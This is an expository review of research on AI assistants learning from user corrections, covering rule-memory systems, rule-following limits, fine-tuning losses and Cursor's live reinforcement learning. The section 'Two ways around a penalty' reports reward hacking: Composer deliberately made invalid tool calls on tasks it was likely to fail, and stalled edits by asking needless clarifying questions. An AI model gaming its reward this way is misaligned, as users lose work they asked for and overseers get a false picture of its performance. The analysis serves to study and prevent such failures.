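The public TellOnce plugins do less than the version in the experiments. In Claude Code, for example, when a model finds a violation, the plugin can only produce an alert, which the agent sees later as guidance. The plugin can stop a reply only if fixed code finds the violation and the user has switched this option on.

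### Results with simulated users

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on ClawArena, where agents answer questions and edit files as new information arrives, and on the travel-planning tasks in MemoryArena. Three simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem, which stores memories in a graph, was the best of the rival systems.

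| Test and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text, no checks | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
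| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate was 39 points lower with TellOnce than with PGMem. Giving the agent TellOnce's rules as plain text accounted for about 24 of those points, and checking accounted for the other 15. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the text made little difference, and checking reduced the violation rate by 16 points. On MemoryArena, the rules accounted for most of the reduction, and checking removed at most another 2.7 points. Checks seem worthwhile mainly when agents often break rules they have read, so it makes sense to measure how often that happens before building any.

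The researchers also removed smaller parts of the system. Giving agents only the relevant rules instead of the full list reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 points. The final round of revisions, just before delivery, reduced them by 2.1 to 5.2 points on ClawArena and by no more than 1.5 on MemoryArena. On ClawArena, most of the benefit of checking therefore seems to have come from reminders and blocked actions earlier in the task.

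Task scores hardly changed. In all six settings, TellOnce scored within about 1.6 points of the best rival system. In another test, on 49 coding tasks, the simulated user gave feedback about how to do the task instead of personal preferences. With Luna, the agents' first attempts scored 38.2, compared with 36.4 for agents that had no memory of earlier tasks. With Sol, the scores were 38.6 and 37.0.

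A serious problem with the evaluation is that GPT-6 Luna wrote the checks, judged the agents' work during the tasks and scored the final results. Agents with TellOnce had therefore revised their work to pass checks by the same model that later graded it. The scorer didn't know which system had produced which answer, but it would still miss the same errors as the checker, so the gain from checking is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The gain from the rules as text is more reliable, because those agents got no feedback from the checker.

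The results also varied widely between the three simulated users. For Luna on ClawArena, the rate for rules as text had a standard deviation of 16 points, about as large as the gain from checking. The researchers also didn't give the rival systems the extra computation that TellOnce used. A violation rate of 34.7% is much better than 73.6%, but an agent that breaks a known preference in a third of its answers would still annoy most people.

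### Whether the content of a rule matters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that randomly chosen rules helped a coding agent as much as carefully selected ones, which seems to make all this effort pointless. They collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. An agent passes a task if its fix passes the project's tests. Their main comparison used 58 tasks that the agent solved only some of the time without rules. It solved 50.0% of these without rules, and 63.8% both with rules the researchers had carefully selected and with randomly chosen rule files. Rules meant for a different kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind (58.6% against 56.9%). The researchers suggest that any set of instructions makes the agent more careful.

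The evidence that rules helped at all is weak. None of the seven sets of rules was significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues rely on all seven beating the baseline, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But they compared all seven with the same single run without rules. If rules made no difference, that run would still come last out of eight about one time in eight. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, averaged over three runs. Compared with that average, the random rules gained only 3.5 points and four of the seven sets did worse.

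In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, rated the whole benchmark "Flawed" in September. Many of the tasks that an agent solves only some of the time may well have bad tests.

More importantly, the study measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it followed the rules. An agent that fixed the bug but left its temporary files behind would pass. Judging the letter to Dana by whether she got her refund would similarly make "Hi Dana," and "We are pleased to inform you that" equally good. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* also measured correctness, over 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, and attributes the agents' failures to a lack of programming skill. If so, no rule about a user's preferences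 would have prevented them.

The study's title comes from another experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time. Removing any of three rules lowered the pass rate by more than five points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised it by more than five points, and all four told the agent to do something, such as "follow the existing code style". The pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points. When the researchers applied the rules one at a time, "do not install new dependencies", one of the three helpful prohibitions, also made the agent fail 4 of 17 tasks that it could usually solve. This is too little evidence to justify rewriting every rule as a prohibition. However, Huang and colleagues found that failures to obey are concentrated among rules that demand an action, so the shop might check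 the rule about listing enclosures more often than the rule against promises.

Gradata's developers also compared real rules with irrelevant ones, and got a different result. They tested four models with and without learned rules and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers blind. The rules raised preference scores by 2.7% to 5.7% and correctness by 0.4% to 3.6%. When the developers replaced the rules with plausible but unrelated ones in the same format, three of the four models got 3% to 10% worse. They conclude that the improvement came from the content of the rules.

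This is a company's brief account of its own product, and its figures are inconsistent. Gradata describes a design of 4 models × 6 conditions × 16 tasks × 3 repetitions, which makes 1,152 trials, but gives the total as 432. That is too few even for three conditions (no rules, real rules and unrelated rules), which would take 576. Gradata also claims that smaller models benefit most, although the smallest one, gemma3:4b, gained less than the much larger DeepSeek V3. Given these problems and the lack of margins of error, the result is only weak evidence.

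The three results are compatible if a rule's content has little effect on whether an agent completes a task but a large effect on whether it does the task the way a particular person wants. Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they measured both on the same answers. Violations fell by more than half in some settings, while task scores stayed about the same. Gradata's control also supports this, and Zhang and colleagues' study doesn't address preferences. A team that tests its rules only by whether agents complete more tasks would therefore probably discard rules that do what its users asked for.

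### How many rules a model can follow

Zhang and colleagues also found that the pass rate stayed between 59% and 67% with anywhere from 0 to 50 rules, and they advise developers not to prune their rule files aggressively. That advice is risky for anyone who needs the agent to obey every rule, because an agent can fix the bug while ignoring all 50.

In the unreviewed preprint *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured how often models obeyed every rule they were given. He asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit or a word to avoid, and checked each rule with code. With 10 rules, 59% to 94% of the essays followed them all, depending on the model. With 80 rules, almost none did. For most models, it made little difference whether the rules were written as a list, a table or plain prose.

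This happens partly because small error rates compound. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of them with probability p^N. The table applies this formula to Claude Sonnet 5, which did best of the five models when given 10 rules.

| Rules | Perfect essays | Expected if each rule stayed as reliable as with 10 | Compliance per rule implied by the formula |
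|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% | Below about 95% |

If the model had stayed as reliable on each rule as it was with 10 rules, it would have written 60% of the essays perfectly with 80. It wrote none perfectly, so it must also have become less reliable on each rule. With 40 rules, it still followed about 96.5% of them, so someone who checked a few rules in a few essays would see hardly any errors, even though three quarters of the essays broke at least one rule.

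In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) proposes measuring a model's limit as the number of rules it can follow at a given success rate. He gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing certain words with others in meaningless text. Each rule was equally simple, and code could check every replacement. The model could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or about 18 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the figures don't apply to current models, but the method would let a team compare models before moving its rules to a new one.

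His review of earlier research includes a test called IFScale, in which the best of 20 models followed only 68% of 500 simple instructions. It also cites a study in which models followed even a single instruction less well as a conversation approached 50 turns. In another study, repeating all the instructions at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points. That is an easy remedy for a long session with a writing assistant.

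Few offices have 80 rules that apply to one letter, but rules accumulate faster than people notice. The Microsoft team's instruction file had nearly 50 rules, standards and checklist items after a month.

Selecting rules for each task keeps the list short, but it can also miss relevant rules. When Zhou and colleagues increased their library from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. If an agent receives 80% of the relevant rules and obeys 90% of those, it will obey only 72% of the relevant rules. The shop should therefore give the model every rule against major and critical errors that applies to a letter, and use automatic selection only for rules against minor errors.

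### Choosing between code and a model

A code check takes little compute and always gives the same answer to the same text. Model checks can cover far more rules but tend to be lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) varied the number of instructions, checked each one with a program, and found a success rate of 21.3% with ten instructions. Kutomanov reports that a model judge put the rate at 65.7%. The judge in that test was an older model, but a gap that size is a good reason to use code wherever possible. Most rules can't be checked with code, though. Huang and colleagues could settle only 13.3% of their verdicts with code alone and needed a model for the rest.

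Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a system from Google Cloud that uses both. It doesn't change the agent, but corrects its output afterwards. Code decides whether a correction rule applies by testing conditions such as "the supplier's name is X" or "the amount is above Y". If the conditions hold, code can put a fixed value in a field, a model can rewrite particular fields, or a model can resume a process that the agent stopped too early. The system keeps the original output next to the corrected one, so anyone can see what changed.

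In Omran and colleagues' system, an expert proposes a rule in ordinary language, and a model turns it into conditions. Code then confirms that the rule matches the case that prompted it and looks for other cases that it would change by accident. If it finds any, the model narrows the conditions, up to three times, before the expert decides whether to approve the rule. These checks fall well short of the guarantee of correctness that the researchers claim, because the code tests only a sample of cases and can send the expert a rule with known side effects, along with a warning. The researchers demonstrate the system on invoices but report no figures for its accuracy.

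Invoices suit this approach because the agent's output is already divided into fields. A letter is mostly prose, so the shop would need a mixture of approaches.

| Requirement | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| The return period matches the policy | Code finds the number of days in the letter and compares it with the policy. |
| The letter opens with "Hi" and the customer's first name | Code, if the record shows who is writing and whether the reader is a customer or a lawyer |
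| The letter promises contact only if someone has arranged it | A model with access to the order record |
| The letter lists everything the customer must enclose | A model compares the letter with the policy. |

Having software insert the return period from the policy would be even better, because the model would never have to copy the number.

Agent Gym also uses a model to look for violations of the written business rules, and reports one only if three runs agree. This removes many false alarms but misses real errors. If one run catches a violation 80% of the time and the runs are independent, all three will catch it only 51% of the time. Requiring agreement is sensible for greetings, where a false alarm wastes as much time as the error. For an unfounded promise, an alarm from one run should be enough to send the letter to a person.

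Checks also need maintenance. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's study of 118 failures by coding agents, classifies only four as rule violations, so better enforcement would have prevented few of them. The developer also lists failures caused by safeguards, such as a background program that synchronised files to keep agents from editing out-of-date copies. The shop should therefore record every alarm and whether the employee agreed with it, and repair or remove any check that employees keep overruling.

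## Training the model itself on corrections

A rule takes up space in every request, and the agent may still break it. Fine-tuning could instead make the model more likely to open a letter with "Hi Dana," without being told to. But the model can also learn from accidental edits and unnoticed errors in the log, so the choice of training signal matters a great deal.

### Three losses from one letter

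In the record of Dana's letter, let x be the request with its context, y the draft, and y' the final version. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training would write y in response to x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability for the original model, which wrote the drafts. The log holds n records, numbered by i. For each of the three signals in an edit, Misra and colleagues give a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible.

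Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, makes the final more probable:

imitation loss = −(1/n) Σ log π(y'ᵢ | xᵢ).

The loss sums one term for each word of the final text, regardless of how much that word matters to Dana. The model is therefore trained to copy every word, including those the employee kept only because they were already in the draft.

The preference signal needs only the weaker assumption that the employee made the letter better. Misra and colleagues use a method called direct preference optimization (DPO):

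preference loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(β × [log(π(y'ᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(y'ᵢ | xᵢ)) − log(π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ))]).

The first logarithm measures how much more probable training has made the final, and the second does the same for the draft. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a higher β keeps the model closer to the original. Before training, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the first logarithm to 2 and lowers the second to −3, the bracket is 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. But the loss would be the same if the logarithms were −5 and −10. The model can therefore lower its loss while becoming less likely to write either version, and the formula doesn't determine what it will write instead.

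The cost signal is the edit distance, cᵢ = Δ(yᵢ, y'ᵢ). Learning from it takes two steps. The first fits a function f that predicts how much editing a draft will need, by minimising the average of (f(xᵢ, yᵢ) − cᵢ)². The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new drafts and training makes the cheaper ones more probable:

cost loss = average of [f(x, y) + β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))],

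where the average runs over the requests in the log and the drafts y that the model writes for them. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from the original. This method assumes that a draft which needs more editing is a worse draft, so the stiff greeting counts seven times as much as the wrong return period.

The three signals also treat silent acceptance differently.

| Signal | What it assumes about the editor | What an unedited draft teaches |
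|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The final is good enough to copy | Copy all of it, including any error the editor missed |
| Preference | The change was an improvement | Nothing |
| Cost | More editing means a worse draft | This draft was perfect |

Unedited drafts add nothing to the preference signal because, when the draft and final are the same, the two logarithms cancel for any model. This makes it the safest of the three signals for an organization whose employees often send drafts without reading them. For the other two, it makes sense to leave out unedited drafts unless they come from an audited sample.

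### An assumption about how people edit

To compare the signals in theory, Misra and colleagues need a description of the editor. Let q(y' | x, y) be the probability that a person who sees the draft y turns it into y'. Their main assumption is a "balance equation",

q(y' | x, y) / q(y | x, y') = π*(y' | x) / π*(y | x),

where π* is the ideal model. Suppose the employee turns the formal version of a letter into the "Hi" version 50 times in 100, and does the reverse once in 100. The ideal model would then write the "Hi" version 50 times as often as the formal one.

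DPO was designed for pairs of texts that a model wrote independently, but here an editor wrote the second text in response to the first. Misra and colleagues show that if the balance equation holds, the pairs still follow the statistical pattern that DPO relies on.

This is a believable description of matters of taste, but it fits corrections of fact badly. Misra and colleagues define the ideal model as one that needs little editing and stays close to the original. Such a model would still sometimes write "60 days", because fixing that error changes only one word. A careful employee who always changes 60 to 30, and never 30 to 60, therefore violates the balance equation. The paper's only example of an editor who satisfies the equation is artificial, with the same edit cost for every change. The researchers list a human study as future work.

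They also assume that the editor has at least some minimum chance γ of producing the best possible text, whatever the draft. Under these assumptions, they prove a bound for each method on how far the trained model can be from the ideal one.

- **Imitation** leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the model learns to write like the finals, and the finals may still fall short. If γ is 0.3, one round of editing closes at least 30% of the gap between the original model and the ideal, but as much as 70% may remain.
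- **Preference** has no such leftover error, so it can learn from people who only partly fix a draft. It depends on the balance equation, though, and needs far more data if the logged pairs are unlike the texts that the trained model might write.
- **Cost** doesn't need the balance equation. It works well if the original model already writes near-ideal drafts fairly often and if a simple function can predict the amount of editing.

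In all three cases, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many examples. A shop can't use the bounds to calculate how many letters to collect, since nobody knows γ for a real employee, but they predict which method should do worse when people edit only a little.

The remaining error in imitation also shrinks if the developer repeats the process. The model learns from the finals, writes new drafts, and learns from the edits to those drafts. With γ at 0.3, at most 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the original gap would remain after five rounds, apart from error due to limited data. Misra and colleagues prove a guarantee for a procedure like this, but their experiments use only one round of training.

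### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues reused the summaries, emails and hidden preferences from the test of CIPHER. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote the drafts, and the larger Qwen3 32B simulated the user. A "strong" user enforced every preference listed for that kind of document. A "weak" user enforced only some of them, chosen at random each time, so it might shorten an email but leave its tone unchanged. For each type of user, the researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails.

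They then tested each trained model on 200 new tasks, always with the strong user. The table shows the number of word edits divided by the length of the draft, averaged over three runs. Dana's letter scored 0.58 on a similar measure. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best method in the same setting.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits | Worst gap |
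|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Imitation did worse with partial edits, as the theory predicts. On summaries, learning from the strong user cut the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, but learning from the weak user's 20,000 edits barely reduced it. Preference training did better with the weak user, but this advantage did not hold on summaries when the researchers tested the same models with Llama 3.3 70B as the user. After training on the weak user's edits, imitation scored 0.77 and preference training scored 0.78.

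Preference training made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the strong user. The bounds don't explain this. A likely cause is that the formula allows training to make both texts less probable, since the models trained with it tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetition before measuring the edits.

The first way of combining the signals is to minimise

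preference loss + λ × imitation loss,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The imitation term probably stops the model from abandoning the final along with the draft, while the preference term lets it learn from partial edits. This had the lowest cost on summaries by a wide margin. On emails with the weak user's edits, it was no better than an untrained model, perhaps because the researchers chose λ by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edits, and not by how much editing its own drafts needed.

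The second way keeps all three trained models and chooses between them during use. For each new task, the software takes the average amount of editing each model's drafts have needed so far, subtracts a bonus that is larger for models it has seldom tried, and picks the model with the lowest result. It soon stops using a model whose drafts need heavy editing, so nobody has to know in advance whether the employees are strong or weak editors. However, some people receive bad drafts before the software has enough data to choose well.

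Combining signals gave the best worst-case results because each single signal failed badly in at least one setting. The two combinations are practically tied, at 0.161 and 0.159, and three runs are too few to distinguish such close scores. With the strong user's emails, switching scored 0.420, slightly worse than every model it chose from, which can only be chance. The results are good evidence against relying on one signal, but much weaker evidence about which combination to use.

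The combined models also do not always learn where a preference applies, even after training on 20,000 edits. Misra and colleagues show one failure in which the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis in a summary about drug development, but the model wrote questions and answers, which belonged to another kind of document.

### Why nobody tested the cost method

The cost method is missing from the table because Misra and colleagues found it hard to implement. Reinforcement learning searches for drafts to which f assigns a low cost, and f will be wrong about some of them. In the theory, they guard against these errors by replacing f with the highest cost that any plausible function would predict, given the log. Computing that requires searching every function that fits the data, which they call impractical.

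A plain edit distance can still serve as a reward when something else checks the result. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) trained a model to repair code with small changes, using a reward that combined edit distance with whether the repaired program worked. A failed repair got a fixed score of −0.2, however small the change. The edits were the model's own rather than a person's, and the code could be tested automatically, which a letter can't be.

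### Training only on the changed words

When an employee changes two words in a sentence, the unchanged words carry little information about what was wrong. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) developed sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), which treats changed and unchanged words differently. They tested it on notes from medical appointments that doctors and scribes had corrected during their normal work, so their evidence came from real users, unlike most of the evidence on fine-tuning.

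SALT first lines up the draft and final to see which words changed. In an example from the paper, "patient takes one aspirin daily" becomes "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The words "patient" and "aspirin" survive, the editor removed "takes", "one" and "daily", and the rest is new. If p is the probability that the model gives to a word after the words before it, the loss for each word is

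- −w log p for a word that the editor kept or added, so that training raises its probability
- −w log(1 − p) for a word that the editor removed, so that training lowers it.

The weight w can differ between the groups. One of the paper's equations applies the second formula to added words. This contradicts the paper's stated aim and is presumably a misprint. For correction C, SALT would make "60" less likely and "30" more likely after "within".

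Whether the model learns something useful from this depends on the context in the record. If x includes the returns policy, many such corrections can teach the model to copy the return period from the policy. If x leaves it out, the model can learn only that "30" tends to follow "within", and it will keep writing "30" after the policy changes. Corrections of fact should therefore stay out of the training data unless the record also contains the source of the fact.

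Yao and colleagues trained models on 1,279 passages edited by seven doctors. The table compares new summaries with the doctors' edited versions and shows how well the models still did on the company's original test data. Both measures run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Words shared with edited notes | Medical terms shared with edited notes | Words shared on the original test data |
|---|---|---|---|
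| Before training on edits | – | – | 36.1 |
| Imitation of the finals | 57.8 | 61.0 | 34.3 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 62.1 | 34.8 |
| SALT, mixed with older examples | 60.4 | 63.4 | 36.3 |

SALT's advantage over imitation is small. Adding one older example for every two edited passages, and treating the older examples as edits too, helped more than the word-level penalties did. It also restored most of the ability the model had lost when trained on the doctors' edits. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its refund letters should also mix in older examples, or the model may get worse at other kinds of writing.

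SALT also beat DPO in a test on GPT-2, a very small and old model, but it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for a large modern one. Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO penalises the whole draft even though most of its words were fine. That is only partly right, since any words before the first change have the same probability in both texts and cancel out. But in Dana's letter the first change is the first word, so nothing cancels. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) also applied both methods to clinical summaries, but it used artificial edits aimed at factual accuracy.

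A related method in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) keeps the text up to the model's mistake and trains on the editor's replacement for the faulty passage. The paper also gives a version of DPO that would push the model away from the original mistake, but leaves the comparison to future work.

None of these methods can distinguish errors from personal preferences. Yao and colleagues recommend separating the two before training, because correcting errors can improve the model for everyone, while a doctor's preferences suit only that doctor's version of the model.

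### Weighting errors by severity

Researchers have tried weighting the loss by severity, but in translation, where evaluators had already marked and graded the errors. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained a model on about 28,000 translations into German and 31,000 into English. For each marked error, the loss was

−w log(1 − P),

where P is the probability of the whole faulty passage and w is 0.1 for minor punctuation, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. At the same probability, a major error therefore counted five times as much as an ordinary minor one. Using the whole passage avoids penalising innocent words. In "Our team will contact you shortly", training can make the promise less likely without making "our" less likely everywhere.

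The method trained the model to imitate the correct words before the first error. It ignored correct words after the error because they continue a text that the model should no longer write. The method matched or beat both imitation and DPO in every setting, but it differed from them in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the severity weights contributed.

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, trained a translation model's weights with reinforcement learning. They gave each word a reward based on errors that another model had found and graded by severity. The table shows automatic quality scores for translations from English into French.

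| Reward for a correct word, and for a minor, major and critical error | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 86.0 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 (ignores severity) | 85.9 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 (standard translation weights) | 86.0 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.2 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.9 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.2 |

The standard weights worked hardly better than ignoring severity. Ramos and colleagues attribute the success of their scale (8, 4, 2, 1) to its gradual steps, since sudden jumps in reward can make training unstable. The size and sign of the rewards evidently matter too, because the scale in the fifth row has equally gradual steps and brought no improvement.

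So weights that work for ranking errors don't necessarily work for training. The scores also measure average quality, so if critical errors are rare, a model could make half as many without changing the average much. Neither study used users' edits for training. For now, it is safer to use severity to choose and check the training data, with a person confirming each serious correction before it is added.

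### Live training at Cursor

Cursor has gone furthest in training on what users do. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change as they type and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

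0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on later suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

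The calculation in this kind of reinforcement learning is valid only for suggestions by the current model, so after each update Cursor has to give users the new version and collect their reactions to it. For Tab, this cycle took one and a half to two hours.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for coding agents. Most of the training for such models happens in simulated programming environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an elaborate copy of the company's own software for this purpose. But as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out, it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Live training takes the person's reactions directly:

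1. Users work with the current version of the model, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its standard tests to look for serious losses of quality.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With live training, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

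A comparison between real users is much better evidence than one with simulated users, but the gains are modest. If the changes are relative, as seems likely, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many people took part. The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewarded, so they can't show whether the code improved in ways users don't notice, such as security. A model can also reduce complaints by pleasing people without doing better work.

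### Two ways around a penalty

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one. It learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

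The trick worked because a reward of 0 for doing nothing is better than any attempt with a negative average reward. Tab's reward includes this option by design, because an unhelpful suggestion is worse than none. Composer's data filter created the same option by accident, and it applied to tasks that users had asked for.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward made the model stop asking. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, but it doesn't publish the new formula.

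Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users complain and each attempt works like a bug report. That is fair for failures users can see, but users didn't prevent either case, and Cursor's monitoring caught the second. Simulated training has similar problems. In the Composer 2 report, Cursor describes a model that began to leave long reasoning in code comments, and one that used only the terminal. The team added rewards for good behaviour when it saw such habits develop.

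A writing assistant could fail in the same ways. If its log leaves out abandoned drafts, the model is not penalized for its worst letters, just as Composer was not penalized for broken calls. A model trained on edit distance might answer every difficult request with a question such as "Which return period applies?", because nobody edits a question. The shop should count abandoned drafts as failures and track how often the model writes a letter.

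### Weights or rules

The two ways of storing a lesson differ most in how much data they need and how easily someone can undo them.

| | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One explicit request, or a few repeated edits | 1,279 passages for Yao and colleagues; 10,000 to 20,000 drafts for Misra and colleagues; billions of tokens per update at Cursor |
| Speed | From the next request after promotion | Hours of training, once there is enough data |
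| Reversal | Delete or change one rule | Restore an earlier version, which also loses later lessons, or retrain |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the list | Only by testing what the model writes |
| Users served | One person, a team or a company | Everyone who uses that version of the model |

If the shop's employees edit 50 letters a day, they will need 200 working days to produce 10,000 examples. They could match the 1,279 passages in about five weeks, but Yao and colleagues started with a model already trained on 52,000 medical conversations. A small shop's returns policy may also change before it has enough letters.

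A model can adapt to a changed preference if training continues. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learned from users' follow-up messages, and it adjusted after the researchers reversed the user's preference 250 interactions into the test. But somebody has to keep correcting the old habit until the model loses it, whereas if the preference is stored as a written rule, an employee who now prefers "Dear" can change one line.

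Training best suits preferences that people can't put into words and lessons that apply to nearly everyone. The company that supplies the shop's writing assistant may see corrections from thousands of businesses, and unfounded promises of contact are probably a mistake in all of them. The company could train the model to avoid such promises if its customers agree to let it use their letters. The employee's "Hi" should remain a rule rather than be trained into the model, because customers of another business may expect "Dear".

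## Corrections that should not be learned

Some corrections make the text worse, even when the person means well and repeatedly makes the same change. Rules and training are both based on the assumption that a correction improves the text.

### When the corrector is wrong

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted how often people's edits to machine translations were wrong. The texts were research abstracts about language technology, translated from English into French. One group of editors worked in that field and edited translations of their own papers where possible. The other group included translators, linguists and translation students. The table covers the 24 translations that both groups edited.

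| What the editor did | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed an error | 255 | 194 |
| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Replaced one error with another | 30 | 33 |
| Turned correct text into an error | 33 | 26 |
| Left an error alone | 68 | 131 |

Of the 719 changes, 59 (8%) introduced an error and 63 (9%) replaced one error with another, so about one change in six would have taught a model something false. Another 148 were matters of preference. The experts missed fewer errors than the translators (19% against 37%), but 8% of their changes introduced a new error, about the same rate as the translators. A company should therefore check changes made by its most experienced employees too.

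Editing still helped a lot. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the average translation scored 61.7 before editing, 87.2 after the experts' edits and 77.9 after the translators'. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) also found that human editing reduced the total number of errors. The study by Minder and colleagues is small, with only four people in the translators' group. An employee who has the returns policy open also probably makes fewer mistakes than someone choosing French technical terms.

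Repeated corrections are no protection against a mistake that several people share. Suppose five employees learned the return period from the same old leaflet. They will all change a correct "30 days" to "60 days", and the false rule will reach a threshold of three as quickly as a true one. A substantive correction needs a source, which someone can check as follows:

1. Write the changed claim as one sentence, such as "Dana can return her order within 30 days".
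2. Find the document that settles it, in the version that was in force when the employee sent the letter. Another letter doesn't count, because it may contain the same mistake.
3. Ask a checker whether the document supports the draft, the final, both or neither, without revealing which is which. People tend to defer to a judgement that someone has already made.
4. Keep the correction if the document supports only the final. If it supports only the draft, discard the correction and write to the customer again. If it supports neither, ask the employee where the information came from and create no rule until the person responsible for the document confirms it.

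A model can do the third step for routine edits, but its reliability depends on what it is asked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model asked to choose the better of two answers often rejected the one that had fixed the user's problem. Asking whether a named document supports each version makes the result depend less on the model's preferences.

### When correctors disagree

Two employees can make opposite corrections and both be right about their own letters, so a rule learned from a correction should have the narrowest scope the evidence supports. The greeting rule should apply to one person, and the ban on unfounded promises should apply to the whole team. A rule for all users of the writing assistant needs evidence from many businesses.

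A system that averages everyone's corrections loses the differences between people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. A model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. The problem grows with each added preference. If 60% of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated questions, only 0.6³, or 22%, are in the majority on all three.

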